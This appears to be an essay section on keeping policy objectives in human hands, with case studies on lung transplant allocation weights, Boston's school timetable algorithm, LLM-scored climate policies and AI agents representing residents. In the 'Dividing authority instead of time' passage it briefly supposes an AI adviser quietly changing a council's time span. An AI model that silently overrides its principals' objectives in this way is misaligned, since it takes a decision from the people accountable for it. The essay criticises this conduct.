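*Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) proposes a way to organize policy advice on the assumption that objectives will change. It describes experts as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators. The experts explore several policy pathways, each with its own objectives, means and consequences, and disclose the disputed value judgments behind them. The public then debates the pathways, and the policymakers choose one. After the chosen policy has taken effect, researchers study its actual consequences, and the next assessment starts from their findings.

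The proposal draws on John Dewey, who thought people could judge an objective only in light of what achieving it would involve. Edenhofer and Kowarsch illustrate this with a hypothetical government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, using carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The cheapest plan relies heavily on bioenergy. Growing the crops changes how people use land, which may release greenhouse gases and raise food prices. The government now has to add food security to its objectives, although nobody had mentioned it at the start, and may have to reconsider the 2°C target.

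Under the decisionist model, experts would have taken the target as given and kept looking for cheaper ways to reach it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also doubt that experts can avoid values by leaving the objectives alone, since ordinary terms such as "efficiency", "vulnerability" and "risk" both describe and evaluate. They also criticize the technocratic model, in which a claim of scientific consensus can hide a political choice. In a German essay from the same year, they recall Weber's warning about experts who present their proposals as if there were no alternative.

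The UN climate panel has partly tried this model. In its 2014 report, the panel's group on reducing emissions compared different levels of ambition instead of recommending one. Edenhofer co-chaired that group, so he is not a neutral judge of how well this worked. The panel presents itself as neutral between political choices, but *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a review of research on its work, finds that the boundary between describing and prescribing is hard to maintain and that there have been disputes over it throughout the panel's history.

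Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that no assessment can cover every pathway, and quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". They want policymakers and other affected people to help choose the pathways, which should reflect the main political positions. This protects positions that already have supporters, but someone would still have to think of a framing that nobody yet defends, such as treating burglary as part of the heat problem.

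*Climate science advice and values*, a 2024 thesis, argues that leaving the final choice to policymakers does not free the model from inductive risk either. Experts still have to decide which consequences have enough evidence to appear on the map. If they leave out the effect of bioenergy on food prices because the studies are weak, the government won't know it has a reason to reconsider.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect the work to be slow and expensive, and acknowledge that many governments would rather not have their policies examined. AI could reduce the cost. An optimizer can recalculate a plan under hundreds of different weights overnight, and a language model can search for side effects in fields the experts don't know. But a system with a fixed objective function would only find the same bioenergy plan sooner. Someone would still have to notice the effect on food prices and be allowed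 to change the objective.

### Dividing authority instead of time

A council cannot reliably finish choosing its objectives before the analysis begins. Its members will discover some of what they want by seeing the plans, analysts will make value judgments along the way, and the weights members give each objective will depend partly on how they are asked. Choosing objectives first is even harder for what Rittel and Webber call wicked problems, because people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it.

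The council can still keep the authority to decide. Suppose it asks for the fewest deaths next summer, and its analyst, or an AI adviser, notices that this objective leaves out everything trees would do. The adviser can report this and ask whether the council wants to look further ahead. If the adviser quietly changes the time span to 40 years, the council may well prefer the resulting plan, but the adviser will have made a decision that belonged to the council. The calculation and the plan are the same in both cases, but in the first the council can say no, perhaps because it has promised relief to people at risk now.

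Under this division, experts may influence the objectives, as Weber did when he said teachers should confront students with inconvenient facts. They should do so openly and leave the decision to someone with a mandate. The division also fits Habermas's pragmatist model if "working together" means that experts may question an objective, but not if it means that they share responsibility for adopting it. Voters can remove a council that chooses a bad objective, but not an analyst or a language model.

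Revising objectives after seeing the results can also let officials justify a plan they already wanted. If trees come out ahead over 40 years, a council that wants air conditioners for some other reason, such as a promise to a manufacturer, could claim that it only ever cared about next summer. To an outsider, this looks just like learning. One test is whether the council can give a reason for the change that would persuade someone who did not know which plan it favored. "The people at risk now cannot wait ten years for shade" would pass this test, but "We have already chosen the supplier" would not. Fast optimizers increase the danger because officials can try dozens of objectives in an afternoon and publish only the one that gives the answer they wanted.

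The council also doesn't have time to consider every judgment its advisers make. The most useful ones to send back are those that could change the recommendation, such as a discount rate close to the point where the trees and the air conditioners score equally. An optimizer can find these only among the weights and constraints it has been given, so the council needs other people to look for missing objectives and unlisted options that could also change the recommendation.

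## Which working arrangements keep objectives in human hands?

In the United States, a points system decides which patient gets the first offer of donor lungs. Patients earn points under several goals, such as saving the people closest to death and choosing recipients who will live a long time with their new lungs. These goals often conflict, so the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules, had to decide how much each one counts. It asked patients and clinicians to weigh the goals and left the calculations to analysts.

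### How the lung weights came about

Between August and October 2020, the network invited people to compare six goals: medical urgency, survival after transplant, help for patients who are biologically hard to match, priority for children, priority for past organ donors, and ease of placement, which depends largely on distance. Nearly 200 people took part, according to the lung committee's minutes (OPTN, 2020). Forty-four percent worked in transplant hospitals, and 31 percent were patients, relatives or donors. Many in this second group lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. Staff thought having informed participants mattered more than having very many.

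The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two goals at a time and judge how many times as important one is as the other. Suppose someone thinks urgency matters three times as much as survival and four times as much as distance, and that survival matters twice as much as distance. These answers conflict slightly, because the first and third imply that urgency matters six times as much as distance. One common way to reconcile them is to take the geometric mean of each goal's comparisons, counting the comparison with itself as 1:

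urgency: (1 × 3 × 4)^(1/3) ≈ 2.29

survival: (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.87

distance: (1/4 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.50

Dividing each result by their total gives weights of about 62, 24 and 14 percent.

The old lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival. The committee members' first answers gave urgency three times the weight of survival, but every group in the public exercise weighted the two much more equally, with survival getting at least 44 percent of the two factors' combined weight. One person at the meeting suggested that participants might have been thinking of survival over many years, while the planned score counted only the first year. If so, the apparent disagreement about values came partly from different definitions of survival.

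According to UNOS, the nonprofit whose staff supported the committee, analysts also modeled the old system from thousands of past lists of ranked patients to work out the weights its rules implied. The old rules worked as if ease of placement had 81 percent of the weight, a figure that probably no one had ever chosen. The committee gave it 9 percent, and the public gave it 10 percent.

The committee went beyond averaging the answers. Staff asked members to read the public's comments, and warned that they might have to explain the benefits of a view they opposed and the weaknesses of their own. Members would then repeat the exercise. They could also change the weights in a software tool and watch patients move up and down sample lists. The committee aimed to agree only on a few scenarios for the national transplant registry to model. UNOS recounts that a team at MIT under Dimitris Bertsimas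 helped the committee explore using mathematical optimization.

The new system began in March 2023. The table shows its weights and the later revision, both from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

| Goal | Measure | Weight from 2023 | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Expected survival over one year on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
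| Outcome | Expected survival over five years after the transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Access | Whether the patient is under 18 or has donated an organ | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology | How few donors match in blood type, immune response and height | 15% | 14.2% |
| Ease of placement | Distance between the two hospitals | 10% | 15% |

Urgency and survival ended up with equal weight, which is closer to the public's answer than to the committee's first one. The score now counts survival over five years instead of one.

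In the first year, the transplant rate rose by 16 percent and the death rate on the waiting list, counting patients who became too sick for a transplant, fell by 29 percent, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years (HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*). After 18 months, HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in six-month survival after transplants. These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of the weights from other changes, such as the significant growth in the supply of donors reported by the registry, SRTR.

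### A change to one weight

In November 2025 the network's board voted to change the committee's weights, raising ease of placement from 10 to 15 percent and reducing all the others in proportion. Hospitals and organ agencies sometimes give lungs to someone other than the next patient on the list, and HRSA's preliminary analysis found that this had become more common since 2023. The board hoped that shorter journeys would lead people to follow the list more often.

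Five points can decide which patient comes first. Suppose a patient far from the donor gets 44 of the 90 points for the other four goals and 2 of the 10 for placement, while a patient nearby gets 37 and 8. Under the 2023 weights, the distant patient leads by 46 to 45. If both keep the same share of the available points under each goal, the revised weights put the nearby patient ahead by about 47 to 45, although neither patient's health has changed. To make up for the distance, the distant patient used to need a lead of 6 points on the other four goals and now needs about 9.5 on the same 90-point scale.

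According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the lung committee had voted unanimously against the change, and early modeling suggested it would increase deaths among patients who are hard to match. The board used an emergency procedure, so the public could not comment beforehand. The change took effect in May 2026, and public comment was open until July 3.

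The board had a serious reason to act, because a list that people ignore cannot serve any of its goals. LifeLink of Georgia, an organization that recovers donor organs, accepted in its comment to HRSA that the board also had the authority to act, but asked it to explain why it had departed from the committee's recommendation. People, rather than an algorithm, chose the weights both times. The dispute is about which people should choose and whether they owe the others an explanation.

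### Boston's school start times

In December 2017, Boston's school district adopted a school timetable that an optimization algorithm had produced. MIT researchers had worked with the district on the plan, and their algorithm did in about half an hour calculations that used to take weeks. The district wanted teenagers to start later, because research links more sleep to better test scores, and it wanted to share the good start times fairly. To keep bus costs down, it moved many elementary schools earlier. The plan changed 84 percent of start times, some by two hours or more, as The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) recounts.

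The district withdrew the plan within weeks. Parents of younger children pointed out that an earlier end to the school day would leave them paying for after-school care (GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017)). One mother said it would have been hard to find a job that fitted her new pickup time, according to WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*. The superintendent conceded that the plan had disrupted family schedules more than officials intended.

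The district had surveyed families about the start times they preferred, but a preference for 8:30 over 7:30 doesn't show what a family would lose by switching. The analysis included bus costs, because the district paid them, but left out childcare costs. If an extra hour of care each day costs $10, a family would pay $1,800 per child over a 180-day school year. A plan could therefore cost parents more than it saved the district, and the optimizer would still count it as an improvement.

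The district could have added disruption to the objective function. If F is the penalty for missing its other goals, the optimizer would then minimize

F(t) + λ Σₛ nₛ |tₛ − tₛ⁰|

where tₛ⁰ is school s's present start time, tₛ is its new one, nₛ is the number of families there, and λ sets how much an hour's change counts. If λ is zero, moving a school by two hours costs no more than moving it by five minutes. A simpler alternative would be a constraint that no school moves by more than, say, 30 minutes. Officials could then have seen how much sleep the limit cost teenagers.

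Limiting change also has a drawback, because it protects families who already have good start times. The district's analysis found that the plan spread these times equally across the main racial and ethnic groups. But the Boston NAACP and two other civil rights groups called the decision "not racially equitable" and expected it to harm families of color, according to a statement quoted by the parents' group QUEST. Both could be right, because the district had measured who would get a good start time, while the civil rights groups were worried about which families the change would hurt.

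Elected officials' appointees on the School Committee approved the plan in early December (Dorchester Reporter, 2017). But the public learned more about the drawbacks the plan had overlooked from the crowded meetings after the vote than from the approval itself. The protest was a late and burdensome way to identify a missing objective.

### Running several worldviews at once

Boston might have found the problem earlier if parents of young children had written their own version of the question. Robert Lempert and Sara Turner demonstrated a related approach in 2021. They used a standard model of a town that pollutes its own lake, and applied robust decision-making to several worldviews at once instead of asking everyone to agree on one first.

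For the council's heat policy, an approach like this could have four steps:

1. Each group writes its own framing. One wants to prevent deaths next summer, another wants to protect the poorest district next summer, and a third looks 40 years ahead.
2. An optimizer finds the best plan for each. These are home air conditioning, cooling centers and trees.
3. The analyst scores each plan by all three groups' measures, and varies uncertain facts, such as how well the trees grow.
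4. The groups look for a plan that all of them could accept, and learn in which scenarios it would fail.

Suppose the first group would accept any plan that averts at least 6 deaths next summer, the second any plan that averts at least 2.5 in the poorest district, and the third any plan that averts at least 150 over 40 years. None of the original plans meets all three minimums. If the council can split its budget, and each program's benefits are proportional to its funding, it could spend half on air conditioners and a quarter each on cooling centers and trees. That would avert 6.5 deaths next summer, about 2.6 of them in the poorest district, and 155 over 40 years.

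This compromise is fragile because it misses the third group's minimum if the trees deliver 6 percent less than expected. An optimizer can look for the split that tolerates the largest shortfall, but that split tolerates only about 12 percent. Beyond that, somebody has to lower a minimum or find more money, and no calculation can settle which group should give way. The method also needs groups that know what they want and have time to take part, and if tenants don't take part, the analysis leaves out their framing of the problem.

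### Language models that supply scores

A language model could make this kind of analysis easier without setting the weights. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) note in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* that models which compare options on several criteria are under-used. Building one takes specialists and a lot of time from busy officials who may doubt that it will help. They therefore had GPT-4 fill in a first draft for people to revise.

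GPT-4 scored 13 local climate policies, such as green roofs and congestion charges, from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria. A standard method called TOPSIS then ranked them. It compares each policy with two imaginary ones, one that has the best score on every criterion and one that has the worst:

Cᵢ = dᵢ⁻ / (dᵢ⁺ + dᵢ⁻)

Here dᵢ⁺ is policy i's distance from the best imaginary policy and dᵢ⁻ its distance from the worst, so a higher C is better.

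Members of the research group, mostly students, had scored many of the same policies themselves. Both rankings had the same four policies at the top, including safer streets and better provision for electric vehicles and bicycles. The rankings differed more on the other policies. Of the 11 policies that appeared in both, programs to rescue unused food came fifth in the people's ranking and tenth in GPT-4's.

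In this design people are supposed to choose the weights, but in the test all 11 criteria counted equally. Nine of them concerned quality of life, one concerned cutting emissions and one concerned adapting to climate change, so quality of life received 82 percent of the total weight. Electric vehicles for the city's own fleet ranked second when only the two climate criteria were used, and ninth when only the other nine were used. Equal weighting still involved a choice, because the share given to quality of life depended on how finely the researchers had divided it.

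The scores need checking as well. Bina and colleagues print GPT-4's explanations for one policy, a ban on gasoline leaf blowers. There, GPT-4 rated the ban 4 to 5 for cutting emissions and 6 for adaptation, but the table used for the ranking lists 9 and 5. Whatever the cause, readers can find the mismatch only because the researchers published both the explanations and the table. The researchers intend the result as a starting point, but they also suggest that officials under extreme time pressure could use it without substantial revision, and those officials would be the least likely to notice a wrong score.

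A different design makes no recommendation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly the text of a proposed AI law relates to five areas: safety, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust and industrial policy. The tool displays the scores on a five-axis chart and leaves the user to judge whether the law is any good. Carvão and colleagues published the tool's weights and code, and they invite users to disagree with both.

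In interviews, 24 experts found the weights too abstract to criticize as numbers. This is a problem whenever people are meant to control the weights. Few people can say whether whistleblower protection should be 10 percent of a safety score. The lung committee had an easier task, because its software showed which patients would move. A council could do the same by showing members which buildings would open, or which district would have one fewer death averted, as they adjusted each weight.

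The experts were better at criticizing the categories. One pointed out that industrial policy is a tool while the other four are goals, a distinction much like Keeney's between means and fundamental objectives. Carvão and colleagues kept the category but added "Economic Resilience" to its name. They had also left out five other areas, including labor, to keep the project manageable, so a law's effect on workers has no axis of its own. The tool also doesn't detect whether a passage promotes or restricts something, so a law that exempted companies from safety testing could get a high score for safety.

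### AI agents as stand-ins for the public

If residents have no time for workshops, AI agents might attend on their behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that each interview one person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system writes the resulting policy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, think such agents could let people contribute to far more decisions than they have time for. Agents could also discuss technical subjects that would take people weeks to learn, or confidential information that a government cannot share with the public.

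In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety among four priorities. They could join a discussion with AI agents, send an agent in their place, or give their views to a single AI system that decided alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated joining the discussion 7.6 on average, sending an agent 6.9, and the single system 6.1. Sending an agent therefore closed just over half of the gap between the single system and taking part directly. On a longer questionnaire, it closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction and 82 percent of the gap in fairness.

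People therefore liked being represented more than being consulted, but they liked speaking for themselves best. The study did not include a discussion with other people, and participants were evenly divided on whether they would prefer an agent to one. Some felt their agents had been too polite, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

Another experiment suggests why. In nearly 6,000 discussions between agents for simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted:

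similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are the percentages that the person and the group give to priority k. Someone who wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would score 80 if the group split the money equally. People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Agents based on Claude also got more for the people they represented than agents based on four other models. A resident who knew this could gain an advantage over a neighbor who did not. Eighty percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

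A more basic objection is that the study's later results concern how agents bargain over the weights of priorities that someone else has already set. Anthis and colleagues first let agents write policies freely, in 1,000 discussions about groups of AI agents that work together. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion stopped at the earliest possible point. To get real disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets with four fixed priorities.

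A person who attends a meeting can also change their mind there or remember something that no interviewer asked about. Participants changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when they sent an agent, a small difference. The resident with the broken elevator might mention it when a neighbor complains about the stairs, but her agent could raise it only if it had come up in the interview. Anthis and colleagues want agents to amplify what people say rather than replace them. For a council, that would mean using agents to find objections early, then asking residents whether they actually hold them.

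### What the CRAFT principles leave out

Governments also have general advice on using language models. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, set out five principles:

- Control: people decide what the model is for, and keep the ability to work without it.
- Rigour: they check its output against original sources.
- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision to which it contributed.
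- Fairness: they look for groups and views that the model has under-represented, and seek information about them elsewhere.
- Transparency: they disclose its use, in more detail the more it contributed to the substance.

These principles would prevent many of the failures that critics of AI in government fear, including invented sources and decisions that nobody takes responsibility for. The fairness principle could also broaden how a problem is framed, if officials apply it to the people a policy leaves out.

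But the principles treat policymaking as information processing with four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, combining it and drafting. They don't include choosing an objective. Fourie and colleagues acknowledge that no part of the process is neutral and that setting priorities is a defining feature of it, yet they give no rule for who sets them. Suppose an official asks a model to compare the council's heat plans, checks every figure, puts her name on the memo and discloses that she used AI. She has met at least four of the principles. But if the model assumed a ten-year time span and she didn't notice, the memo still recommends air conditioners because of a time span that nobody chose.

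An agency could fix this with a small addition to the accountability principle. The named person would have to list the objectives, time span and options, and answer for them as well as for the text.

### A procedure assembled from these cases

No agency uses the following six steps as a set, but each draws on something that worked, or was missing, in one of the cases above or in the earlier research on framing.

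1. People write down the problem before they see any model output. They include the objectives, the time span and who counts. Simon and Siebert's procedure starts this way too.
2. The analyst works through at least two framings. Someone who disagrees with the first one writes the second.
3. A named commissioner owns the objectives and the weights, and chooses between the framings or combines them.
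4. The analyst logs every change to the formulation, with the reason, who or what proposed it, and who would gain or lose.
5. The final report identifies which conclusions depend on the framing, and discloses where a model made a choice.
6. Anyone may ask the commissioner to reopen the framing, and gets a written answer by a fixed date.

Each step costs something, and an office in a hurry could turn any of them into a formality.

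| Step | Main cost | Short version for urgent work | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write first | An hour or two for several people | Half a page from one official | The official copies a model's answer |
| 2. Two framings | A second analysis | The same plans scored on one other objective | The analyst picks a rival that is sure to lose |
| 3. Named owner | A senior person's attention | The owner settles only the choices that could change the result | The owner signs without reading |
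| 4. Log | A few minutes per change | Software saves each version, and a person adds reasons later | Every entry reads "technical correction" |
| 5. Report | About a page | One sentence beside the recommendation | The same disclaimer appears on every report |
| 6. Reopening | Possibly weeks, if many people object | A fixed date for review after the decision | Everyone gets the same letter back |

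The first five steps might take the council three or four days of staff time, which is little for a program that costs $2 million. Even the short version may take too long for a minister who wants an answer by this afternoon. An AI adviser can help most with the second step, since it can score the same plans on another objective in minutes. It helps less if the second framing needs new data or different options. To assess housing repairs, for example, someone would have to find out how hot the apartments get.

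The third step is weak without the second. As the department head's budget proposal showed, a council's approval of a single offer is little evidence of how good the offer is. A commissioner who has to choose between two framings at least has to notice that they differ, though she might still pick the one listed first. Her analyst could ask her to write one sentence, in her own words, on what the rejected framing would have protected, which takes a minute and is hard to do without having read both.

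The log needs to describe the effects of each change as well as the reason for it. When CarCorp switched to credit scores, "missing data" would have alarmed nobody, but "borrowers below 500 no longer reach any dealer" might have started an argument. Likewise, raising the weight of distance in the lung score from 10 to 15 percent sounds minor, but a patient far from the donor would want to know that distance now counts for 50 percent more.

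Reopening is the hardest step to limit. If anyone can reopen a decision at any time, a landlord who dislikes the housing plan can delay it for years by raising one objection after another. The commissioner could let the policy go ahead during a review unless someone shows a risk of serious harm, and could refuse objections she has already answered. She should also respond to arguments instead of counting letters. The Lung Transplant Foundation offered a template that supporters could submit in less than a minute, and several comments to HRSA repeat the same paragraphs. Copies of the same argument should count as one argument, though they do show that people care about it.

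The combination is new, so the only evidence is about its parts. Dong and Yakura's experiment with metaphors supports the first step, and Quinn and colleagues' comparison of reservoir formulations supports the second. Neither study involved a government making a decision.

The lung system comes closest to a real test. Patients and clinicians compared the goals, the committee chose scenarios to model, and analysts kept publishing results after the system began. But the network had already defined the problem as ranking patients on a list, and nearly two and a half years still passed between the public exercise and the first transplant under the new score. A department that has a week and has not agreed on what its problem is could not expect the same procedure to work as well.
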